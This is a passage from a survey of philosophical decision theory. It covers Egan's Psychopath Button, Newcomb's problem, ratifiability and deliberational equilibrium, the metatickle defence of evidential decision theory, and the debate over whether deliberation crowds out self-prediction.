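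Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls the man Johnny and supplies numbers.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Johnny starts with a credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath. Conditional on pressing, the probability is 0.9, and conditional on not pressing it is 0. His initial beliefs give

U(press) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9,

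so CDT ranks pressing above not pressing. Once he is sure that he will press, the value of pressing falls to 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. If he becomes sure that he won't press, its value rises to 10. Neither act is ratifiable.

Egan concluded that pressing is irrational and refraining is rational, because nobody should choose an option they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He rejected CDT on this basis but did not propose a replacement. Refraining is also rational under EDT, which assigns pressing an expected value of −89 and refraining a value of 0.

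Philosophers disagree about how much the case proves. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's examples and revises CDT to fit them. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that they add nothing to the existing arguments against CDT, so anyone who is not persuaded by Newcomb's problem can ignore them. Others keep CDT and deny that it implies that Johnny should press. They argue that his first calculation leaves out what he learns by making it.

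### Arntzenius on decisions without regret

Arntzenius has no strong intuition about whether Johnny should press. He is troubled that Johnny can foresee regretting either decision. He takes from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" the maxim that a rational person should never be in that position. He supports a version of it by comparing one's better-informed future self to a friend who shares one's values and original beliefs but has since learned something he is not allowed to reveal. It would be foolish to ignore such a friend's advice.

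EDT violates the maxim in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer knows that if it looked into the opaque box, it would then prefer taking both boxes, whatever it found. CDT satisfies the maxim there but violates it in the Psychopath Button, where Johnny regrets pressing as soon as he is sure that he will.

Arntzenius proposes that Johnny should raise his credence in pressing gradually, as in Skyrms's model, rather than jump to certainty, and should revise his credence that he is a psychopath along the way. If c is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10 − 110c, which equals the value of not pressing when c = 1/11. Since c is 0.9 times his credence in pressing, c reaches 1/11 when his credence in pressing is 10/99, or about 10%. At that point, the two acts look equally good to Johnny, so he has no reason to revise his credences. (Arntzenius's figures differ slightly because of slips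 in the arithmetic.)

Arntzenius calls the result a *mixed decision*, but he doesn't mean that Johnny spins a wheel with a 10% chance of pressing. People rarely have such a device, and adding one would change the problem by adding options. For Arntzenius, making a mixed decision is just ending a rational deliberation with certain act credences. His theory therefore assesses Johnny's credences. Johnny will still either press or not, but the theory doesn't rate either act as rational or irrational, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least".

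Arntzenius also eventually drops the process of deliberation. He reasons that an ideally rational agent would never have the wrong credences, so it must always be in equilibrium, and the step-by-step model only serves to show that an equilibrium exists. Without a starting point, nothing determines which of several equilibria the agent is in. He therefore adds the requirement that no other equilibrium have a higher utility. The equilibria in the matching-predictor problem are worth 90, 59 and about 54.5, so his ideal agent is in the one worth 90, where it is certain that it will do A.

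The rider specifies which equilibrium an agent ought to reach, but the maxim against regret doesn't support it. An agent certain of doing B has nothing to regret, since it believes that switching to A would leave it 49 worse off. Arntzenius's only argument for the rider is that a worse equilibrium would be somewhat unfortunate for an ideally rational person. The rider also relies on comparing 90 with 59, the evidential values of the two acts. A causal theorist who refuses to choose by such values in Newcomb's problem therefore needs a reason to use them here.

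### Joyce on informed beliefs and picking

Joyce also thinks that an agent should deliberate to equilibrium, but for him the reason is that it should act on good information. He set out this view in papers of 2012 and 2018. An earlier version, in Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, separates evaluating acts from acting on the evaluation. At every moment, an agent should evaluate its acts by their causal expected utility given its current beliefs. It should act on the evaluation only if two further conditions hold:

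- Its beliefs take in all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence about what it is likely to do.
- Its beliefs are consistent with high confidence that it will do an act that maximises expected utility.

Joyce applies these conditions to another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion. You are considering whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. In Joyce's version, 30% of people like you have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, against 10% of those without it. You therefore start with a credence of 0.28 that you will shoot, and shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But shooting is the better option only while you think it unlikely that you will shoot. Once you notice that you prefer shooting, you have evidence that you have the nerve, and so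 that you have the lesion, which means that under Joyce's conditions you may not act yet.

The conditions hold only when your credence in having the lesion reaches 1/2 and the two acts tie. Your credence in shooting at that point depends on how you revise your other beliefs. If you hold fixed the probability of the lesion given each act, it ends at 0.6. If you hold fixed the probability of shooting given the lesion and given its absence, it ends at 0.4. Joyce associates the first method with an agent who thinks the lesion doesn't constrain its choice, and the second with one who sees its choice as partly an effect of the lesion. He leans towards the second but has no decisive argument for it. Both methods end in a tie, so the advice is the same.

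At the tie, Joyce permits you to shoot or to refrain. He interprets your remaining act credences as the strength of your motives, so a credence of 0.4 in shooting means you lean somewhat against it. You then *pick*, that is, you select one of several equally good acts by a process that doesn't respond to differences in utility. Once you have picked, you will believe that the other act would have been better, and you could have foreseen this. Joyce doesn't count foreseeable regret against an act that maximised expected utility given the best information you had when you chose.

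Under Joyce's conditions, the act an agent settles on in the matching-predictor problem depends on its initial confidence in each act. An agent that starts at even odds prefers B, so it must keep deliberating until it is certain that it will do B. Certainty of A would satisfy the conditions equally well. Joyce's view therefore makes the worse equilibrium fully rational for an agent that reaches it by deliberating, whereas Arntzenius's rider forbids it.

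Picking has its own problems. Gallow describes one case in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of the collection that contains Joyce's 2018 paper. You must choose between two vials, one of which contains poison. A predictor that is right 60% of the time has put the poison in the vial it expected you to choose. For a trivial sum, you can let a coin whose outcome it can't predict choose for you, which raises your chance of survival from 40% to 50%.

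Under CDT, you still shouldn't pay for the coin. When you think yourself equally likely to take either vial, each seems 50% likely to be safe, and neither costs anything. Joyce advises you to deliberate to that point and then pick. But you know that the picking process leads to the poison 60% of the time. Joyce agrees that if you first had to choose between using the coin and leaving yourself a later choice between the vials, you should pay for the coin. Gallow can't see why the advice should change when the picking follows at once, since in both cases a process biased towards the poison settles the choice after you finish reasoning. This is a strong objection to the claim that you can't go wrong at a tie, because your own beliefs imply that one way of breaking the tie is safer than another.

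### What a mixed decision is worth

Neither Arntzenius nor Joyce can rely on a mixed decision to avoid these difficulties if the predictor foresees how it will turn out. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, traces the mistake to how Skyrms and Arntzenius value the status quo. They average the current utilities of the acts, weighting each by the probability of the act.

Plommer uses a bet to show why this average can be wrong. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A friend proposes that if Tom turns out to be a cat, you bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom turns out to be a dog, you bet $100 that Tim is a cat. Each bet on Tim is fair on its own, so their average value is zero. But you are certain to lose $100, because the two animals are the same species and Tom's species therefore determines both which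 bet you make and whether it wins.

Similarly, if a predictor foresees the act that results from a mixed decision, each act should enter the average at its value on the supposition that the agent does it. For a decision M that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise,

U(M | M chosen) = p × U(A | A chosen) + (1 − p) × U(B | B chosen).

For Johnny's equilibrium this gives 10/99 × (−89) + 89/99 × 0, or about −9. Under the same credences, pressing for certain and refraining for certain are each worth 0. Once Johnny has settled on the mixed decision, he therefore regrets it again, because he would rather have chosen either act outright.

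The result holds for any such mixture in any two-act problem in which neither act is ratifiable, provided that the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed. With M chosen, the advantage of switching to A for certain is

(1 − p) × [U(A | B chosen) − U(B | B chosen)],

which is positive because B isn't ratifiable. The case is different if the predictor can foresee only the probabilities in a mixed decision and not the resulting act. The simple average is then correct, and the right mixture is ratifiable. But such a predictor would spoil Death in Damascus, since the man could escape half the time by tossing a coin.

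Plommer argues that the Psychopath Button does not belong with the second kind of case, though someone might object that it does because a psychopath's brain can't predict a random process any better than a coin can. If Johnny's final act were independent of his mental condition, Plommer replies, pressing would not be evidence of psychopathy, which contradicts the description of the problem.

In the matching-predictor problem, Plommer's formula has the opposite effect. If the predictor is 90% accurate about the final act, a mixed decision is worth 90p + 59(1 − p), compared with 10 + 80p for A and 59 − 8p for B. The mixture beats A by 49(1 − p) and B by 39p. An agent committed to any mixture therefore has no reason to switch to either act, so even more options are ratifiable than before.

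Arntzenius can answer that Plommer treats mixed decisions as options, whereas Arntzenius treats them only as act credences, which are still in equilibrium. But Johnny must still act, and if he presses, he regrets it. Plommer regards this as a separate and serious objection, to which Arntzenius has no adequate reply. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's argument about which credences the agent should end with, and rejects only Joyce's further claim that the agent may act at random. He adds that rationality can't require a ratifiable decision when there isn't one.

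### Armendt on acting before equilibrium

A causal theorist could also reject the requirement altogether. Armendt holds that CDT applies at every moment of a deliberation, in or out of equilibrium, and that it endorses whichever act has the highest expected utility by the agent's beliefs at that moment. On this view, Johnny should press if he has to act at once, but he should refrain if he acts after realising that he probably will press, because his evidence has changed.

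This gives Armendt a direct reply to Egan. Egan judges an act by beliefs that the agent forms later, then blames CDT for a recommendation it no longer makes given those beliefs. Egan's intuition also depends on stopping the deliberation at a point that favors his verdict. An agent who has become sure of refraining has good evidence of not being a psychopath, so pressing looks safe again.

Armendt also has practical objections to a strict equilibrium requirement. Deliberation takes time, and an agent may do better to act early than to keep refining its beliefs. The equilibrium can also be hard to find when payoffs are uneven. Armendt suggests that once an agent sees that its deliberation would end in a tie, it should just pick one of the tied acts, and Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this advice too. It doesn't apply to the matching-predictor problem, where deliberation usually ends with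 one act clearly ahead. There, Armendt's view gives the same result as Joyce's from every starting credence, because the act that looks better at the start also looks better after deliberation.

Even where an agent can achieve stability, requiring it may conflict with other principles of rational choice. According to the sure-thing principle, roughly, if two options are equally good unless some event occurs, an agent should choose between them by supposing that the event does occur. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that a decision theory that keeps this principle can't give stable advice. If so, anyone who makes equilibrium a condition of rationality has to give up a principle that many find at least as plausible as that condition.

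### Problems without an equilibrium

Schwarz once hoped to defend ratifiability by counting states of indecision as options. In the problem with the black and white boxes, this makes indecision between the two boxes ratifiable, and much better than opening neither. But he already wondered what to advise an agent who would be punished for being undecided.

In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz pursues this worry and reaches a conclusion similar to Plommer's. If Death can foresee how the man's indecision will resolve, staying undecided means certain death, while choosing either city outright seems to offer an even chance of survival. So no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz sharpens the case by supposing that Death always foresees the result of indecision but is right about outright decisions only 60% of the time. The man would survive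 an outright decision 40% of the time, so he should apparently make one, although he'll regret whichever he makes.

Retreating to Arntzenius's view, on which indecision is only a set of credences, doesn't clearly help. Schwarz imagines that Death's sister strikes the man down if he ends his deliberation unsure of what he will do. Arntzenius excludes predictors that react so abruptly to an agent's credences, because he takes physical laws to be continuous. But this wouldn't exclude a sister whose chance of striking rises smoothly with the man's uncertainty. Giving each option a credence of one half would then be an equilibrium, even though it would put him in the most danger.

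Dmitri Gallow objected in a comment that an equilibrium still exists if indecision is one of the options. This equilibrium gives no probability to indecision and equal probability to the two cities. But being evenly split between the cities seems to be the same indecision that the theory has just ruled out, so he thinks the deliberational theory should not count indecision as an option, because that would lead to a contradiction. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but held that deliberation can still end in it, and that a theory that recommends it must take its disadvantages into account.

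Schwarz is unsure what to conclude. Such an agent may face a dilemma in which every act is forbidden, or decision theory may give no verdict or an indeterminate one. He also considers a backup rule for choosing among unstable acts, and tests the idea on a case in which a stable act exists but looks terrible. In this case, Dionysos has probably foreseen whether you will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs.

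| | Forecast Aleppo | Forecast Damascus | Forecast Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, but it almost guarantees a loss of 20, while you would probably lose 1 at most by going to one of the other cities. A causal theorist could defend going to Homs in the same way as two-boxing, since someone who expects to go there is better off going. Schwarz sees the appeal of this defence but also considers letting an agent evaluate groups of acts. "Aleppo or Damascus" is ratifiable as a group and much better than Homs, so the agent could restrict itself to that group and then choose either city.

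Gallow prefers a rule that compares how much good each choice would seem to do once made. Someone who goes to Aleppo will think it is 9 better than Homs, while someone who goes to Homs will think it is only 5 better than Aleppo, so Gallow also avoids Homs. If the two payoffs of −25 were −30, he would go to Homs, because it would then seem 10 better than Aleppo to someone who went there.

The two proposals agree about Dionysos but disagree about the matching-predictor problem. Schwarz's rule selects the best ratifiable group, which is A alone, at 90. Gallow's rule selects B, because an agent that does B will believe it has gained 49 by not doing A, while an agent that does A will believe it has gained only 39 by not doing B.

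## The view that full self-knowledge leaves a single equilibrium

The problems so far all depend on an act being evidence about something the agent can't influence. In the early 1980s, Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that this evidence disappears once an agent knows its own mind well enough. If so, an agent that follows EDT will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends, wherever its deliberation starts.

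### Tickles and metatickles

A *tickle* is a signal that already carries any information the act would give. Huttegger imagines an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger if, and only if, the predictor has put the million in the box. The agent then learns nothing more about the box from its choice. The tickle *screens off* the act from the state, meaning that the probability of the million given the tickle and the act is the same as given the tickle alone.

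Jeffrey works through a medical example in a later text, *Chapter 4: Decision*. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that a gene might cause both. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 50% and 1%. A smoker who is 30% confident they have the bad form should expect cancer with probability 0.093 if they continue and 0.025 if they quit. EDT therefore favours quitting, by 1.8 on Jeffrey's scale of value. But a smoker who knew which form they had would expect the same risk either way, and EDT would favour continuing, by 4.2 with the bad form and 4.96 with the good one.

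Smokers don't usually know their genes, but Eells argued that they don't need to. A gene can influence a rational person's choice only through what they believe and want, so someone who knows their own beliefs and desires already has whatever information the choice could give about the gene. Eells called this self-knowledge a *metatickle*. If T is the metatickle and C the common cause, the assumption is that

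P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

Once the agent knows T, the common cause makes no difference to the probability of the act, so the act is no evidence about the common cause. It is then no evidence about the state either:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

With these probabilities, the EDT formula becomes the CDT formula. In Newcomb's problem, the common cause is whatever feature of the agent made its choice predictable.

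Jeffrey argued in 1981, without appealing to a common cause, that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has when it finishes deliberating, so an agent that knows these learns nothing further from the act. Huttegger objects that neither argument explains how an agent gets this knowledge. You can know that you favour one box now without knowing what you will favour after more thought.

### Skyrms's two equilibria

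Skyrms tested the idea by modelling the deliberation. Let q be the agent's credence that it will take both boxes, and let g be the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. The difference in evidential value is

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000g − 1,000,

so one-boxing looks better whenever g is above 0.001. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, g starts at 0.8. If it stayed there, any undecided agent that moved towards the better-looking act would end by taking one box.

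But a constant gap would mean that the agent learned nothing about its own mind. To represent what Eells and Jeffrey meant, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

An urn model that Jeffrey later used produces such a gap. The agent thinks of its choice and the prediction as two independent draws from one urn, which holds tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. If every proportion is equally likely, the probability that the predictor drew a "1" is 2/3 if the agent drew a "1" and 1/3 if it drew a "2". The more confident the agent already is about the urn's contents, the less it learns about the predictor's ticket from its own. In Jeffrey's model the gap is q/(1 + q) for q up to one half, and it falls symmetrically as q rises from one half to 1.

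| Credence q in taking both boxes | Gap g | V(one box) − V(both boxes) | Direction of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −$500 | up |
| 1/999 ≈ 0.001 | 0.001 | $0 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | $8,901 | down |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | $332,333 | down |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | $8,901 | down |
| 998/999 ≈ 0.999 | 0.001 | $0 | none |
| 0.9995 | 0.0005 | −$500 | up |

There are two stable equilibria. An agent whose credence in two-boxing starts above 998/999 becomes certain that it will take both boxes. If the credence starts between 1/999 and 998/999, it drifts down to 1/999 and stays there. Below 1/999, the gap is too small to favour one box, so the credence rises to 1/999. A credence of exactly 998/999 is unstable, and so is complete certainty of one-boxing, since the slightest doubt would grow until the credence in two-boxing reached 1/999.

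Skyrms described the agent stuck near one-boxing as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". EDT ranks the two acts equally for this agent and so permits either, whereas CDT forbids taking one box. The metatickle defence therefore fails for nearly every starting point in this example. Jeffrey reached a result more favourable to the defence with the same urn by letting the agent's opinion keep moving towards one end or the other. If it moves far enough, two-boxing looks better at both ends. But if the agent's credence moves towards whichever act looks better, it never gets that far on the one-boxing side, because it turns back at 1/999.

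### Eells's appeal to urgency

In *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, Eells (1984) answered with a different account of deliberation. He kept the shrinking gap but dropped the rule that credences simply follow the act that currently looks better. His agents also feel some urgency to act, so they avoid staying undecided as time runs out. Eells argued that an evidential deliberator of this kind takes both boxes.

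Huttegger objects that this replaces EDT with a new theory that includes parts of it. EDT represents what an agent wants by the values the agent assigns to outcomes. Whether the agent hurries or procrastinates isn't part of those values, yet in Eells's model it can determine the choice. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing, and the urn example gives a reason for this doubt. An agent that is indifferent between the acts and 99.9% sure it will take one box could satisfy its wish to be finished by taking one box.

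### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps the rule that credences shift toward the act that looks better but changes how the gap closes. In Skyrms's model, it closes only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. But deliberation can end in indecision, and then the agent's choice still carries information the agent has not taken into account. In the urn example, the gap is still 0.001 at 1/999. Huttegger thinks this misrepresents a metatickle, which should make the act uninformative whether or not the agent has reached a firm decision.

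He therefore treats the two conditional probabilities as variables of their own. Let m₁ be the probability of the million given one-boxing and m₂ its probability given two-boxing. Alongside q, they change by a separate process, the *independence dynamics*:

- If m₁ is greater than m₂, m₁ falls and m₂ rises.
- If m₁ is less than m₂, m₁ rises and m₂ falls.
- Once they are equal, they stay equal.

The agent's state is now a point in a cube with dimensions q, m₁ and m₂. The points where m₁ = m₂ form a diagonal plane, which Huttegger calls the *Eells-Jeffrey manifold*. On this plane, the agent learns nothing about the box from its act.

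In Newcomb's problem, every path from an undecided state leads to two-boxing. If m₁ − m₂ is less than 0.001, two-boxing looks better, so q rises. If the difference is greater than 0.001, q falls at first, but the difference keeps shrinking and eventually drops below 0.001. It never grows again, so from then on q rises towards 1. The agent may come very close to deciding on one box before q starts to rise, but it can't settle there.

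The agent's final opinion about the million is less definite. Huttegger first considers a simpler case in which m₁ and m₂ always add up to 1, so they must meet at one half. When they vary independently, they can meet at other values. Huttegger shows that, with a further assumption, the agent ends up certain that the box is empty, but his main argument does not require this.

The turn can take a very long time. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves every unit of time, and the logarithm of the odds on two-boxing changes in proportion to its current advantage. The gap drops below 0.001 in just under ten units, but one-boxing's advantage until then was so large that q needs about 1,150 units to return to its starting value. An agent that stopped after a hundred units would judge two-boxing better by $1,000 and still be almost certain that it would take one box.

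### The assumption that does the work

Huttegger's result depends on the gap continuing to close whatever the agent currently expects to do, even when the two acts are tied. In Skyrms's model, deliberation ends at a tie. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent should stop there if its act is still correlated with the contents of the box, since it may have more to learn. He adds that even if the independence dynamics paused at a tie, the tie would be unstable, because two-boxing would pull ahead if the gap narrowed even slightly more.

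This is a good reason not to treat Skyrms's tie as final, but it assumes something close to its conclusion. Once an agent regards its act as uninformative, however it came to do so, EDT agrees with CDT and recommends two-boxing. The claim that thinking about a choice makes the choice uninformative therefore needs a defence. Huttegger argues that an agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule determine its choice, so an agent that fully knows these has nothing left to learn from the choice itself.

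David Lewis objected in 1981 that such a defence would cover only fully rational agents with complete self-knowledge, whereas a decision theory should also guide agents who can't tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also hard for ordinary agents to apply, because they must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and for that purpose he thinks it fair to assume an agent who can apply them.

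Huttegger concedes that the gap may never close for an agent who believes that hidden factors influence its choices, so that a predictor could know more about how it decides than it could ever find out by reflection. He doesn't think this belief is irrational, but he says that an agent who holds it doesn't expect to act with *integrity*, by which he means choosing purely on the basis of its credences, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. It expects not to be fully effective as an agent, and it may take one box.

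With the usual payoffs, EDT recommends two-boxing only once the gap falls below a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor with even a slight advantage over the agent's self-knowledge could therefore be enough for EDT to still recommend one-boxing. This makes the concession larger than it sounds, because the original story gives the agent every reason to think that the predictor has such an advantage. Huttegger points out that an agent following CDT would also not believe that its reasons fully determine what it does, though it would still take both boxes.

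In Jeffrey's smoking example, the gene fixes the smoker's chance of continuing at 90% or 50%, and deliberation will not bring that chance near 0 or 1. Jeffrey eventually concluded that the smoker is discovering a fact rather than making a decision, and that Newcomb problems in general are not genuine decision problems.

A theorem in Skyrms's paper on ratifiability implies a further difficulty when the predictor is perfect. If an agent gives a mistaken forecast a probability of exactly zero, it can't coherently raise that probability just by thinking. Otherwise a bettor could get a bet on a mistake from the agent for free and later sell it back at a positive price, guaranteeing the agent a loss. So the conditional probabilities stay at 1 and 0, and the gap can't close. Skyrms acknowledged that a defender could say suitably rational agents should never start with such extreme probabilities.

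### Self-reinforcing problems

Newcomb's problem is an easy test for the claim that self-knowledge leaves a single equilibrium, because two-boxing is better in both states. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) tests Eells's defence on a case without a dominant act. You would like some popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. When there is popcorn, and only then, a message flashes on the screen too fast for you to notice. You are suggestible, and you are nearly sure that you'll go for popcorn only if the message is influencing you, so going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

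CDT recommends staying in your seat, since there is almost certainly no popcorn. EDT recommends going, because as you become more confident that you will go, you also become more confident that there is popcorn. Sobel grants that deliberation might eventually make your act uninformative, but by then you would be nearly sure of the popcorn, and going would still look best. He concludes that metatickles don't always make EDT agree with CDT, and in particular that they can fail to do so where no act dominates. A later paper, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), extends the argument to ideal agents who attend to their metatickles.

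A defender of Eells could say that Sobel's deliberator misreads its own inclination. If you know that you lean towards going because of a calculation, the leaning is not evidence of a hidden message. Your confidence that there is popcorn should then stay low, and you should stay in your seat. This reply is less useful when a predictor has studied how the agent calculates, because the predictor would then have foreseen an inclination produced by calculation.

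*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* gives a general test for problems with two acts and two states. The test compares the points in Huttegger's cube where the acts are equally good with the points where the act gives no information about the state. In Newcomb's problem, these form two parallel planes, so an agent on the no-information plane always prefers two-boxing. If the planes cross, different acts are better on different parts of the no-information plane, and the outcome can depend on the details of deliberation.

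In Death in Damascus they do cross. The paper gives survival a value of 10 and death 0, and subtracts 1 for the journey to Aleppo. Staying and fleeing have equal expected value when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays and the probability that he is there if the agent flees add up to 0.9. The paper assumes that these two probabilities move towards each other in equal steps, so their sum never changes. If Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, they add up to 1, and the agent becomes certain that it will stay in Damascus. The agent also ends up giving even odds to Death being in Damascus, which is hard to reconcile with believing that Death is right 99% of the time about where the agent goes.

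In the matching-predictor problem, equal steps would have a similar result. The two conditional probabilities of a forecast of A would meet at one half, so the agent would always end at B, yet it would give only even odds to the predictor having foreseen this. It is more reasonable to let the gap close while the agent continues to believe that the predictor is right 90% of the time. The overall probability of a forecast of A then stays at 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the agent's credence that it will do A. If g is the remaining gap between the probability of that forecast given A and its probability given B, the evidential values differ by

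V(A) − V(B) = 88p − 49 + g(100 − 110p).

At the initial gap of 0.8, A is ahead by 31 for every value of p, as in the usual EDT comparison of 90 with 59. When the gap has closed, the difference is 88p − 49, the same as under CDT. Full self-knowledge therefore makes EDT agree with CDT here by giving the EDT agent the same two stable equilibria as before, with the border between them still at p = 49/88.

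Skyrms found the same contrast by considering an agent that knows it will maximise causal expected utility and knows how it will break ties. Such an agent can be sure it will choose a ratifiable act. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but both acts are ratifiable with the nice demon, who rewards whichever act he predicted. Skyrms concluded that for agents with this much self-knowledge, the hard cases are those like the nice demon, not Newcomb's problem.

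The equilibrium that an evidential deliberator reaches in the matching-predictor problem depends on how fast it comes to know itself. When the agent gives A and B equal credence, A looks better until the gap falls below 1/9. If the gap closes slowly, the agent's credence in A rises past 49/88 before B can overtake A, and from then on A looks better however small the gap becomes. If the gap closes quickly, B overtakes A first and the agent ends at B. Huttegger's conditions don't determine how fast the gap closes relative to the change in credence. That didn't matter in Newcomb's problem, but here it determines whether the agent's expected payoff is 90 (at A) or 59 (at B).

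## The view that a forecast of one's own act should carry no weight

In most of the theories discussed so far, an agent's credence in its own act helps determine which equilibrium it reaches. Two positions remove that influence. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should have no credences about its present options. Plain EDT allows such credences, but they cancel out when the agent compares its acts.

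### The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

In 1977, Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi allowed agents to have credences about other people's choices and about their own future choices, so the strong thesis covers only the choice an agent is making now.

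Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong thesis but claims less for it than some critics suppose. Levi accepts that an agent could assign probabilities to its own acts without contradicting itself. He argues that these probabilities would be useless for deliberation, and that problems arise when the agent uses them to calculate expected values. An agent that follows CDT uses them this way in the matching-predictor problem.

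### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn and Levi both start from the idea that the bets an agent would accept reflect the agent's credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain regards 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains.

Spohn pointed out that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act reveals no particular probability that it will do the act. Suppose act X is worth 50 to an agent and act Y is worth 55. A bet that costs 90 and pays 100 if the agent does X has a net gain of 10, so the agent should buy the bet and do X, for a total of 60. A bet on X that costs 1 and pays 11 has the same net gain, so the agent should buy that one too. Yet the first price is 90% of the prize and the second is about 9%.

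Levi's argument concerns an agent that prefers X to Y and can bet that it will do X. The agent can guarantee a win by doing X, so it should pay any price up to the full prize. Its fair betting rate is then 1, and if that rate is its credence, it is certain that it will do X. Levi also holds that an act is an option for an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so X would be its only option. The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

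Rabinowicz replies that if the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the agent's betting rate is a poor measure of its credence, but the agent may still have one. In Hájek's example from *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), you are confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but if you stood to win a million dollars by doing so, you might well lie awake worrying about it. The bet would change the probability, but you had a credence before anyone offered it.

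Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that the principles of choice would have no use. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally may still have to deliberate to find out which act is rational. It may also be certain that it won't do something it is able to do. These replies are convincing. An agent in the matching-predictor problem that is sure it will do B can still compare the acts, find A worth 10 and B worth 59, and confirm it has a reason to do B.

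Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. In Frank Ramsey's model, credences are dispositions to choose some gambles over others. A gamble on one's own present choice only adds a reward to one of the options, so it can't measure a credence, and the strong thesis holds. But the model is easy to extend. An agent could carry a digital assistant that estimates how likely the agent is to do each act, and we could count those estimates among the agent's credences. Whether the strong thesis is true then depends on what we mean by "credence" and "agent".

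### Practical freedom

A second argument for the thesis appeals to freedom. An agent can regard its act as an event to predict or as something up to the agent, but supposedly not as both at once. Rabinowicz connects this idea with Kant's distinction between seeing an action as part of nature and seeing it as free. Price argued in an earlier paper that an agent has no evidence, from its own perspective, about how it will choose.

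Hájek answers that a deliberating agent usually has more evidence than an onlooker. It may know about its past choices in similar situations, and it can notice that it is leaning toward one option. An act can also be free even if someone predicts it. Your friends can predict what you will order for dinner without denying that the order is up to you, and Hájek sees no reason why you can't do the same.

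Joyce, who criticised Levi's thesis in 2002, agrees that agents have beliefs about their present acts but thinks these beliefs are unusual because they are so closely tied to the causes of the act. He argued in 2007 that this tie lets an agent create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between its acts and the state of the world. Joyce concludes that an agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that this principle captures most of what attracted people to Levi's thesis. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, also argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view, which is the paper's preferred target.

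If Joyce is right, an agent that starts at even odds in the matching-predictor problem has more freedom than Skyrms's model allows. It could form the belief that it will do A, which would make A the better act. But it could equally form the belief that it will do B, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either belief. Ignoring the evidence is also safe only if that evidence bears on the forecast solely through the act. If the predictor has seen the agent do B in a hundred earlier rounds and relies on that record, the record is evidence of the forecast whatever the agent now intends.

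Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft posted by the Aristotelian Society, challenges the idea that being certain of a choice prevents you from making it. If a friend who knows you well assures you that you will adopt a child, and you believe it, you still have to work through the reasons and decide. You can settle whether you will adopt by looking at the evidence, but you settle whether to adopt by weighing the considerations in favour of it.

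Hieronymi also distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that doesn't depend on your decisions. If a genetic condition gives you a 30% chance of an illness that nothing you do can affect, you have nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain only because you are certain how you will decide. This is a good answer to the argument from freedom, and it applies to an agent that is sure of its act in the matching-predictor problem. However, it applies equally whether the agent is sure of A or sure of B, since either way the agent has reason to do what it expects to do.

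### Losing the forecast along with the credence

Another problem for the strong thesis is that credences constrain one another. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have a credence that she will be worried either.

A predictor creates the same kind of link. If f is the agent's probability that the predictor forecast A, then f = 0.1 + 0.8p, so

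p = (f − 0.1) / 0.8.

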